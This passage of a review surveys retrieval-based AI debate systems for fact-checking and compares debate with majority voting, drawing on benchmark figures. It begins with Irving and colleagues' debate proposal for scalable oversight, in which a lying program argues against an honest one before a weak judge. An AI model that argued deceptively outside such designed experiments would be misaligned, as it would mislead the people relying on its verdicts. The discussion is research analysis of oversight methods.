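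Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest program and a lying one each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The lying program could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. The honest program won 88.9% of the time.

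For retrieved evidence, the argument makes three assumptions:

1. Both sides can find the evidence. A debater can't point out an omission if the search missed the passage for both sides.
2. The judge can recognise which evidence is decisive.
3. A false position is harder to defend than a true one. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is a matter for experiment.

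*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the last assumption holds for statements that are hard to check. Irving and colleagues also warn that judges may cling to what they already believe and may struggle with a case that rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because a debate tends to concentrate on one disputed point. The judge should also reward a debater who shows that nobody can settle the question, but if that argument wins too easily, every debate will end with it.

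The systems described below use this proposal's debate format but not its training. Irving and colleagues wanted models to debate each other many times during training, so that dishonest strategies would lose and disappear. A trained model could then answer questions without a debate. Each model could also choose its own answer, so neither had to defend a false one. In the retrieval systems, the debaters are ordinary language models following a prompt. In two of these systems, the prompt assigns one model to support the claim and the other to attack it, so one of them must argue the wrong side whenever the claim has a definite answer. The theory doesn't predict that honesty will win under these conditions, so the evidence has to come from tests of the systems themselves.

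### Five places to put the search

In DebateCV (*Debating Truth*; He, Li and colleagues, 2026), both sides share one fixed evidence set. MADAM-RAG (*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*; Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives each document to a separate model. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one debate about the search queries and another about the answer. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the two debaters use different search tools. PROClaim (*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*; Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) searches on behalf of each side and keeps searching as the debate develops.

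| System | What the debaters read | Searches during the debate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebateCV | The same evidence set | None | One judge, trained for the task |
| MADAM-RAG | One document each | None | A model that combines the answers |
| Debate-Augmented RAG (Hu and colleagues) | One reads the retrieved documents, the other reads none | Only while debating the queries | One judge |
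| Tool-MAD | Results from Wikipedia for one, from the web for the other | New queries every round | The debaters if they agree, otherwise a judge |
| PROClaim | A shared pool, with searches for each side | New queries from each side every round | Three judges, by majority |

### One claim through a debate

DebateCV is meant for cases where the search finds the needed evidence but the model does not read it correctly. One example from He and colleagues is the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. HerO, a trained single model, refuted it because one source put the figure at 36% in 2008. The model overlooked the newer figure of 52%, which was also in the evidence set.

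Another claim in their study is that New Zealand's Abortion Act doesn't require medical support for babies born alive after an abortion. The debate went roughly as follows:

1. The program gave both debaters the same retrieved evidence and told one to support the claim and the other to refute it.
2. The supporting debater argued that the law contains no such duty, and cited the rejection of an amendment that would have introduced one.
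3. The opposing debater quoted the Act itself, which states a duty to provide medical care. It added that the amendment had failed because it was redundant.
4. The judge decided that the text of the Act was stronger evidence than the rejected amendment, and returned *refuted*, which was correct.

HerO and an untrained single model had both labelled the claim *supported*, because their verdicts took account of the rejected amendment but not the existing duty. In general, the judge also summarises each round and ends the debate when the arguments stop changing.

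In one debate, a debater had to argue against the true claim that the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. It argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, 27 October, and the judge rejected this. Such a strained argument fits the idea that false positions are harder to defend, but He and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate successes. When people rated 50 of the debates, they judged that in 96% of them the debaters were likely or very likely to have defended their assigned sides with relevant evidence and good reasoning. The wrong side therefore often has a respectable case, and the outcome depends heavily on the judge.

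### Training the judge

The untrained judge in DebateCV did badly. He et al. attribute this partly to its tendency to return *not enough evidence* or *conflicting evidence* when the evidence was decisive. It may have tended to avoid contradicting either debater. Two confident arguments for opposite verdicts can also make a question look unsettled, even if one is much weaker.

To train the judge, the team first ran untrained debates on the 3,068 claims in AVeriTeC's training set, using the annotated evidence. For the 936 claims where the verdict was wrong, GPT-4o received the correct verdict and explained how it followed from the debate. The team then trained the judge on all the debates, with their correct verdicts and explanations.

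The next table shows accuracy on 500 other AVeriTeC claims. Llama 3.1 8B gives the verdict in every row. HerO and InFact had the best and second-best retrieval in the 2024 competition.

| Method | Annotated evidence | Evidence retrieved by HerO | Evidence retrieved by InFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 76.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| Majority vote of three untrained models | 78.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
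| Single model, trained (HerO) | 80.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Debate, untrained judge | 66.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Debate, trained judge | 83.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

Without training, the debate was less accurate than asking the same model directly, and on retrieved evidence it was less accurate than always answering "refuted", which scores about 61% on these claims. Training raised the debate's accuracy by 19 points on HerO's evidence, but it beat the trained single model there by only 2.6 points, or about 13 claims in 500. On InFact's evidence it led by 5.8 points. He and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant. On the AVeriTeC score, which also takes evidence quality into account, the lead on HerO's evidence was 1.8 points.

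The debaters used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the judge. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6%, when both the debaters and the judge used Llama 3.1 8B, so the stronger model doesn't seem to explain the result.

What the judge learned is less clear. Before training, it gave a verdict of *not enough evidence* on 25.0% of the claims that had a different label. After training, it did so on 0.4%. Since that label is rare in AVeriTeC, a judge can improve its accuracy by hardly ever using it, without getting better at weighing arguments. The 0.4% figure doesn't show how often the trained judge still gave that verdict when it was correct. Using the label less may explain much of the 19 points. It doesn't explain the debate's lead over HerO, which was trained on claims from the same dataset and could have learned to do the same.

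Two other results support this. A judge trained only on the debates it had originally got right reached 63.0% on HerO's evidence, while one trained only on the 936 corrected debates reached 70.8%. An untrained judge also needed less help if it was a stronger model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the untrained debate scored 65.4% on HerO's evidence, slightly more than the 63.8% GPT-4o scored alone. With annotated evidence, however, it did worse than GPT-4o alone (78.8% against 81.6%). These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less likely to fall back on a neutral verdict.

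Most of the debates ended after one round, in which each side speaks once. In the published breakdown, the trained judge settled 330 of the 500 claims at that point and was right on 79% of them. It was right on 62% of the 151 claims that took two rounds and on 11 of the 19 that took three. Claims that last longer are probably harder, so the decline doesn't mean that the extra rounds did harm. Most of the system's correct verdicts came from one-round debates.

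Readers may also value the debate's explanations. He and colleagues asked 36 people with postgraduate training in journalism or communications to compare its explanations with HerO's for 50 claims. On a five-point scale for how clearly and fully the explanations presented the evidence, they gave the debate 3.67 and HerO 2.60. Both systems had been right on all 50 claims, so the comparison doesn't measure how convincing the debate's explanations are when its verdict is wrong.

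### One model per document

In MADAM-RAG, each model reads a single document and answers the question from that document alone. No model has to take a side. Another model, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The document models then read this explanation and may revise their answers. The process runs for up to three rounds.

For example, if the question is when Michael Jordan was born, one model may have a document about the basketball player and answer 1963, while another has a document about a professor with the same name and answers 1956. A third has a falsified document that gives 1998. The aggregator should report 1963 for the player and 1956 for the professor, and leave out 1998. A single model reading all the documents together might miss the professor because fewer of them mention him.

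Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs to test whether a system can do this. It contains 500 ambiguous questions, with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each. Each correct answer has one to three supporting documents. For each question, up to two more documents contain misinformation, made by replacing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and up to two others are irrelevant or of poor quality. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and none of the false ones.

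The table compares MADAM-RAG with a single prompt containing all the documents. FaithEval tests resistance to misinformation, and AmbigDocs tests ambiguous questions.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

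The gains are large when a question has only one kind of problem. They are much smaller on RAMDocs, which combines several kinds, and the gain there with Llama is nine questions out of 500. On FaithEval, a single prompt is also a weak baseline. Astute RAG, which checks documents against each other and against the model's internal knowledge, scored 37.1% with Llama and 44.6% with Qwen, so MADAM-RAG leads it by only 6 and 13 points.

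Most of the improvement on FaithEval came before any debate. With Llama, MADAM-RAG scored 37.8% after a single round, in which the document models hadn't yet seen each other's answers. Reading the documents separately and combining the results accounts for about 10 of the 16 points gained over the single prompt, and later rounds added about five. On RAMDocs, more rounds raised precision only slightly, from 67.4% to 68.6%, and the responses included slightly fewer of the correct answers.

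Giving every document its own model also doesn't solve the problem of copied sources, because three websites that repeat one blog's mistake would each get a model. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case by adding up to three documents that promoted the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy but remained more accurate than either. RAMDocs tests answers to questions rather than verdicts on claims, so none of these figures directly measures how well the method would check a claim.

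### Debating what to search for

Hu and colleagues apply debate to both the search and the answer. In the search debate, one model argues that the current queries and results are good enough, and another argues for changing or adding a query. A judge chooses between them, and this repeats for up to three rounds. Two models then debate the answer. By design, one first answers from the retrieved documents, and the other answers from memory without seeing them. They exchange answers, and a judge picks the better one.

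Only one model is given the documents, because two models with the same evidence might simply accept it. In one debate, the models were asked whom Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The model with the documents first named a girlfriend, Nina, although one document said that he married Laurie Forman. Its opponent named another character, Jackie Burkhart. The exchange made the first model recheck its evidence, and in the second round both models changed their answer to Laurie Forman.

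Hu and colleagues tested each debate separately, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each dataset. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA contain multi-step questions, while most questions in Natural Questions need only one fact.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 38.2% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Query debate only | 38.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% |
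| Answer debate only | 34.4% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| Both debates | 36.8% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

Debating the queries had little effect, probably because it rarely led to more searching. On the two multi-step datasets, whose questions need several linked searches, the system ended with an average of 1.17 queries per question, which is hardly different from single-pass retrieval.

The answer debate added about 64 correct answers across 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, but much of the gain seems to have come from the models' memory. Roughly two thirds of it, about 41 answers, was on the 338 questions for which the retrieved documents didn't contain the correct answer. Accuracy on those questions rose from 7.1% to 19.2%. Giving both debaters the documents lowered the full system's accuracy from 28.8% to 22.0%, which also suggests that the model working from memory helped. Relying on memory is fine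 for answering questions but less useful for checking claims against sources.

### Two tools and new queries

In Tool-MAD, one debater searches an index of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, with three documents retrieved per query. Each gives its own verdict instead of defending an assigned side. After the first round, each debater reads the other's answer and can write a new query in response. For example, if the Wikipedia debater answers that Acme recalled no heaters, the web debater might search for the text of a recall notice.

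A program scores each answer on how directly it addresses the claim and on faithfulness, the share of its statements that the retrieved documents support. The debate ends early if the two verdicts match and the scores are high enough. After three rounds without agreement, a judge decides.

Jeong and colleagues used 200 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER, FEVEROUS, AVeriTeC and FAVIQ. The table gives average accuracy.

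| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| One model searching Wikipedia (ReAct) | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| Debate without retrieval (MAD) | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Debate on evidence retrieved once (MADKE) | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD gained 3 points over a debate whose evidence stayed fixed. With Llama, it gained 17.5 points, but the fixed-evidence debate did slightly worse than Llama without any evidence, so this larger gain probably reflects a problem with the baseline. The results are also quite uncertain, since the interval around Tool-MAD's accuracy with GPT-4o-mini extends about 6 points in either direction on each dataset.

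Tool-MAD's 62.0% on AVeriTeC with GPT-4o-mini is about the score from always answering "refuted". The prompts offer only three verdicts, so the system cannot return *conflicting evidence*. A live search could find the fact-checkers' own article about a claim, and the description of the method mentions no filter for this. Access to any such articles doesn't seem to have helped much, however, since two debaters using web search did no better on AVeriTeC than two using Wikipedia.

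### Searching for each side

PROClaim goes furthest in giving each side its own evidence. It uses the roles of a court, with a plaintiff who supports the claim and a defence that attacks it. The claim that Acme's heaters caused 40 house fires in 2019 would go through these steps:

1. A model splits the claim into parts, such as whether the heaters caused fires that year and whether there were 40. The program runs one search for each part.
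2. A model writes one query meant to find support and another meant to find counter-evidence.
3. A model scores each passage from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and the program multiplies the scores. Passages above 0.5 enter the debate, those from 0.1 to 0.5 are marked as disputed, and the rest are dropped. If the blog's scores are 0.9 and 0.7, its product is 0.63, and the blog is admitted. The fire service's report gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A buyer's guide with a relevance of 0.1 and a credibility of 0.7 gets 0.07 and is dropped.
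4. In every round, each side says what evidence it still lacks and proposes a query. A model acting as the court can reword the query before the search. Both sides then argue, criticise their own performance and may call an "expert witness", which is another language model playing a specialist.
5. After at most ten rounds, the two sides swap positions and debate again from the beginning.
6. Three judges, each a different language model, read both debates and vote.

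New passages enter the debate only if they differ enough from the passages already there:

$$\text{novelty}(d) = 1 - \max_{p \in \text{pool}} \cos(\mathbf{e}_d, \mathbf{e}_p)$$

Here **e** is a passage's embedding and cos is the similarity between two embeddings. The novelty threshold is 0.20, so a copy of the blog with a similarity of 0.95 has a novelty of 0.05 and is rejected. This prevents copied text from piling up. But because the formula doesn't measure whether passages agree, a correction that gives four fires instead of 40 in otherwise similar words could also be rejected.

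Chowdhury and colleagues tested PROClaim on 120 claims from Check-COVID, which collects claims from news about the pandemic, and used PubMed abstracts as evidence. The table shows the results of removing one component at a time. It also includes results from a single call with retrieval to each of the models that play the plaintiff and the defence.

| System | Correct out of 120 | Accuracy | Passages per claim |
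|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (the plaintiff), one call | 103 | 85.8% | 19 |
| PROClaim | 98 | 81.7% | 68 |
| Without self-criticism | 97 | 80.8% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (the defence), one call | 96 | 80.0% | 19 |
| With one judge | 94 | 78.3% | 69 |
| Without swapping sides | 93 | 77.5% | 54 |
| Without renewed searches | 89 | 74.2% | 38 |
| Plain debate | 86 | 71.7% | 5 or 12 (the published tables differ) |

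PROClaim judged 12 more claims correctly than a plain debate did, but it also had several times as much evidence. It did worse than GPT-5-mini reading 19 passages in a single call. Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call leaves no record of how the arguments developed and can't test whether a model would argue just as well for the opposite verdict. These advantages of debate help someone audit a verdict but don't make it more accurate.

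The 81.7% is a majority vote over three complete runs, which scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. That 16-point range is larger than the difference between the full system and a plain debate, so the effects of single components are very uncertain. At least one run was right for 95.8% of the claims, and Chowdhury and colleagues regard this as a level the system could reach. But a user wouldn't know which run to believe, and since every claim in the test is either supported or refuted, three coin tosses per claim would be right at least once for 87.5% of them.

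PROClaim also counts an inconclusive verdict as *supported*. Chowdhury and colleagues compare this to a criminal trial, where a defendant goes free unless the prosecution proves its case. Ai and colleagues adopted the opposite rule for scientific claims, putting the burden of proof on the claim. PROClaim's rule affects its score because one of the three judges often answered "inconclusive" on true claims, and the rule turns such an abstention into a correct verdict whenever the panel as a whole is inconclusive. The test set excluded claims with too little evidence, so it couldn't reveal the rule's main weakness, which is that users outside such a test would see *supported* on claims that nobody had settled.

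In single runs on other datasets, PROClaim scored 72.0% on 100 health claims and 78.3% on 60 claims from FEVEROUS. Chowdhury and colleagues describe these as proof-of-concept checks.

### Retrieval, training or argument?

The headline comparisons often change several things at once. The next table collects the comparisons that come closest to isolating one of them.

| What was added | Accuracy before → after | What else differed |
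|---|---|---|
| The same search tool for both debaters (Tool-MAD) | 51.8% → 63.3% | Nothing reported |
| A different tool for each debater instead (Tool-MAD) | 63.3% → 71.0% | More varied evidence for the debate as a whole |
| Renewed searches (PROClaim) | 74.2% → 81.7% | Debates of varying length, up to ten rounds, instead of always three |
| Training for the judge (DebateCV) | 53.8% → 72.8% | Nothing reported |
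| Training for a single model (HerO) | 62.4% → 70.2% | Possibly the prompt |
| Debate before an untrained judge (DebateCV) | 62.4% → 53.8% | More text for the judge to read |
| Debate before a trained judge (DebateCV) | 70.2% → 72.8% | More text for the judge to read |
| Later rounds on FaithEval (MADAM-RAG) | 37.8% → 43.1% | More model calls |

Retrieval gave the debaters in Tool-MAD a large advantage, mostly from having search tools at all and from using two different ones. Writing new queries in response to the opponent, the part that depends on debate, added only 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS, 1.0 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ. PROClaim's renewed searches appear to have helped more, but removing them also lengthened the debates, from an average of about 5.5 rounds per claim to exactly six, three in each of two debates.

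Removing the renewed searches raised agreement between the judges from 0.47 to 0.60 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while accuracy fell. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret this as judges becoming confident in the same wrong conclusions, and see it as another sign of the value of new evidence. However, removing self-criticism raised agreement almost as much, to 0.59, and hardly changed accuracy, so agreement between judges isn't a dependable sign of either truth or error.

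Longer debates did not reliably improve accuracy. Tool-MAD's accuracy on FEVER peaked at three rounds and fell slightly at four. In Debate-Augmented RAG, accuracy on HotpotQA was 28.2% without an answer debate, 33.4% with one round and 30.8% with three. Hu and colleagues suggest that long debates drift away from the question.

DebateCV offers the best evidence that debate can help a claim checker, because its trained judge and the trained single model had the same evidence and the same underlying model. Even so, the 2.6-point gain may not come from having the debaters take opposite sides. The judge also read two other models' analysis of the evidence, and two analyses that didn't take sides might have helped it as much. Giving a trained judge such analyses would test this directly. For PROClaim, the equivalent test would be to give GPT-5-mini the 68 passages from the finished debate and ask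 for a verdict in one call. If it did as well as the judges, the debate would have been useful mainly as a way to find evidence.

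## Does debate beat cheaper ways of spending the same computation?

A debate takes several model calls, and many methods become more accurate when they make more calls. A developer could also use those calls to ask one model about the claim several times independently and take the most frequent verdict, which is called a majority vote. If researchers compare a debate only with a single call, they credit the debate with gains that a majority vote might also have produced. When He and colleagues compared DebateCV with a majority vote, they had trained the debate's judge but not the voters. Chowdhury and colleagues compared PROClaim with single calls.

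### Why a vote works and when it fails

Suppose five verifiers each judge a claim correctly 70% of the time, there are two possible verdicts, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

The vote is about 14 points more accurate than any of the voters.

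Five copies of one model fall short of 84% because they share their training and so many of their mistakes. Suppose the model always misreads the same fifth of the claims, and each answer on the rest is right 87.5% of the time. A single answer is right 70% of the time overall, but a vote of five is right only 79% of the time, and adding more votes cannot raise that above 80%. Voting lowers accuracy on claims where the wrong verdict is more likely. If each voter is right 30% of the time, the majority of five is right 16% of the time.

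Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for how many independent answers a set of similar ones is worth. If *N* answers have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes.

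Debate could help where voting fails, since one model that used the decisive passage might persuade four that missed it, but the four might also persuade that model to change its answer.

### Three ways to check the same 300 claims

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026), by the same team that traced evidence from search to verdict, compares methods using equal amounts of computation. Pavlíček's team took 300 AVeriTeC claims and gave every method the same evidence for each claim, usually eight passages. The passages mixed the annotators' question-answer pairs for that claim with pairs written for other claims on similar subjects. No method could search for more evidence. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence, so always giving the same answer would score at most 35%.

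The first method was a single call to a verifier, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The second asked the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took a majority vote. The third, which the team calls a Tribunal, worked like this:

1. An advocate proposed findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the evidence.
2. A challenger, which didn't see the advocate's reply, proposed counter-evidence and missing qualifications, also with quotations.
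3. A program checked that each quotation was in the passage it cited.
4. An auditor read the quotations without knowing who had proposed them or what they were supposed to show, and judged whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did neither.
5. The program admitted a finding only if the auditor's reading matched the proposer's. It returned *supported* or *refuted* if the admitted findings all pointed one way, and abstained if it had admitted none.

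The advocate and challenger never answered each other, so this tests dividing the work and auditing it rather than exchanging arguments.

The team also tried using the Tribunal to correct the single verifier. If the Tribunal reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the verifier's. Otherwise, the verifier's verdict stood. In the table, any verdict other than *not enough evidence* counts as decided.

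| Method | Right, out of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of those right | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier, 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone, 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B verifier corrected by the Tribunal | 195 | not reported | not reported | about 21,000 | 157 |
| One verifier, Qwen 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 | 123 |
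| One verifier, Gemma 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 | 59 |
| One verifier, Nemotron 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 | 18 |

The vote and the correction each improved on the single verifier by about three points but used roughly five times as many tokens. The uncertainty intervals are 0.3 to 6.7 points for the vote's gain and 0 to 6 for the correction's, so both gains are small and neither method is detectably better than the other. The Tribunal on its own did worse than a single call.

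The vote gained little because the five readings shared most of their errors. All five agreed on 200 claims. If the readings, each right 62% of the time, had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 215 claims. The single verifier and the vote were both wrong on 94 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 81 of those.

### Where the Tribunal lost verdicts

The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the single verifier had been right on 63 of them. The auditor usually caused the abstention. The program admitted 208 of the 388 proposed findings. Of the other 180, the auditor found neither support nor refutation in 129 and the opposite of the proposed relation in 27.

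In the remaining 24, the auditor agreed with the proposer but one of the program's rules blocked the finding. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the figures in the evidence were 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The 9B, 27B and Gemma verifiers all refuted it. The Tribunal abstained because a rule meant for web pages required the claim to state the period of a numerical comparison. The validation rules in the group's other study discarded correct verdicts in a similar way.

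The Tribunal also failed on all 45 claims with conflicting evidence, whichever models filled its roles. The program can return a verdict of conflicting evidence only if it has admitted findings on both sides, which happened in only two of the Tribunal's 958 verdicts across six versions. The single 9B verifier got seven of the 45 right. It also did better on the other 255 claims, getting 179 right compared with the Tribunal's 164.

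The correction worked better because abstaining no longer carried a penalty. The Tribunal reached a verdict on 166 claims, correcting 16 of the verifier's mistakes but changing 7 correct verdicts to wrong ones.

A reader who wants to inspect the reasons for a verdict might still prefer the Tribunal to the vote, because the Tribunal records the quotations behind each verdict. Nobody has checked how good these records are on the 300 claims. In an earlier run, the team read three of the Tribunal's corrections and found that two rested on faulty reasoning.

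### The auditor decides

The team tested five more versions of the Tribunal, changing which model played which role. The choice of proposers hardly mattered. Versions with the same auditor had the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, while versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes had the same outcome on only 72% to 75%. Nemotron, by far the weakest verifier, did no visible harm as the challenger.

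A larger auditor did not improve the results. Given findings from the same 9B proposers, the program admitted 106 supporting findings with the 9B auditor and 68 with the 27B auditor. The Tribunal got 69 supported claims right with the 9B auditor and 47 with the 27B auditor. The procedure behaves much like a second verifier that reads one quotation at a time and is as cautious as the auditor's model.

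The 27B model was equally cautious as a single verifier. It returned *not enough evidence* on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model. For example, one true claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, but the 27B model did not.

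This result is poor evidence that smaller models make better verifiers. The team had developed the prompt with the 9B model. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the larger model applied that requirement more literally. All the models also ran in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The result does show that a developer who replaces a small model with a larger one should test the verifier again.

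### Do different models make different mistakes?

If copies of one model share errors, using models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. The team measured shared errors with error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of claims on which two verifiers are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their errors were independent. If each verifier is right on 60% of claims, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. If *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 76%, *κ* is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5.

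*κ* was 0.78 between the 27B Qwen verifier and Google's Gemma, but only 0.52 between the two sizes of Qwen. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of these. So replacing the 27B auditor with Gemma didn't make the Tribunal's errors any more independent of the 27B verifier's.

The largest gain came from pairing models that differed in caution. When a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor corrected the 27B verifier's verdicts, the number of correct verdicts rose from 156 to 186. But the 9B verifier also got 186 right in a single call.

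### Verdicts without evidence

The team then removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims, so the right response was nearly always to abstain. The 9B verifier still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims (14%), the 27B verifier on 21 (7%), the 9B Tribunal on 38 (13%), and the Tribunal with a 27B auditor on 25 (8%).

For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the unrelated passages said that some statement had come from "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but a quotation check can't detect that a passage is about something else.

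Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the annotators' label, so some probably came from the model's memory or from passages that happened to be relevant to the claim. The models that gave verdicts less often here also abstained too often when the evidence was complete, and none of the models was good at telling the two situations apart.

### Debates and votes without retrieval

Four other studies compare debate with voting more directly, because their debaters read each other's answers. None involves retrieval, and their questions are mostly maths problems and exam questions rather than claims to check.

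*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) had five copies of a model answer each question and revise their answers over several rounds, then compared the result with a vote over the five initial answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small models and compared three debaters answering over three rounds with a vote over nine independent samples, so both methods used nine answers per question. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) let each method generate up to 960 tokens per question. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over 20 answers with a debate among four models on a matched compute budget.

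| Study and model | Questions | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | Seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% (best version) |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% (best version) |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | Maths, knowledge, common sense | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-step questions | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
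| Hu and colleagues, Ministral 3 8B | Multi-step questions | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, Ministral 3 8B | School maths | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen 3 4B | Maths, science, exam subjects | not reported | 71.6% | 74.8% |

Two of the average differences come mostly from a single task. Qwen 2.5's vote beat its debate mainly on simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks both averaged about 73%, although the vote used only the opening answers. Most of the debate's lead in the last row comes from 60 questions in one subject, moral judgement, where the debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that subject, the lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8.

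The computation measured also depends on which tokens are counted. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because each model had to read the others' answers in every round. For five models, the growing transcripts filled the space available for text, so the models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate at first seemed to score 1.8 points lower than voting, but the difference disappeared after the team allowed more space.

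Debate also failed to beat voting when teams combined different models. On average, 80 teams of three scored about one point lower when they debated than when the same models voted on nine independent answers, the same number the debate used. Debating did correct more answers than it spoiled (7.6% against 4.0%), and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

### Why exchanging answers may add nothing

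Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a model's belief as a tally of imaginary answers, to which it adds every answer it reads. Suppose the tally is seven right and three wrong, so the model gives the right answer 70% of the time. It now reads five answers from models with the same belief. On average 3.5 of them are right, and the new belief is

$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.70$$

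A debate may raise or lower the belief, but the average across debates stays where it started, which makes the belief a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five models did stay roughly flat from round to round.

The argument depends on the assumption that models count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. Debate is supposed to help by giving models those reasons, so the result applies only to debates in which no model recognises a good argument. To see how much recognising good arguments could help, the team ran a version that would be impossible in real use, in which the program had the right answers and stopped models from abandoning them. With Qwen, a five-round debate then scored 83%, against 77% for the vote.

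Zhao and colleagues turn this into a condition for when debate beats a vote:

$$\text{gain} = h\,r + u\,n - v\,d$$

The vote is right on a share *v* of questions. On a share *h* the vote is wrong but at least one opening answer is right, and on a share *u* every opening answer is wrong. Debate corrects a share *r* of the second group and *n* of the third, but makes the answer wrong on a share *d* of the first. If the three groups contain 60, 25 and 15 questions respectively, and debate corrects eight of the 25 and one of the 15 but gets four of the 60 wrong, accuracy rises by five percentage points. If the models all make the same mistakes, *h* is close to zero and debate has few right answers to recover.

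Debate sometimes corrects a wrong answer that all the voters agreed on. With Llama on multi-step questions, debate corrected 47 wrong votes, 17 of them unanimous, but it also changed 37 right votes to wrong ones. (Hu and colleagues report that 66% of the corrected votes were unanimous, but their counts give that figure only if two-to-one votes are included.) Debate helped most when all three voters disagreed, raising accuracy from 16% to 35%. Holding a debate only in those cases beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, though neither gain is statistically significant.

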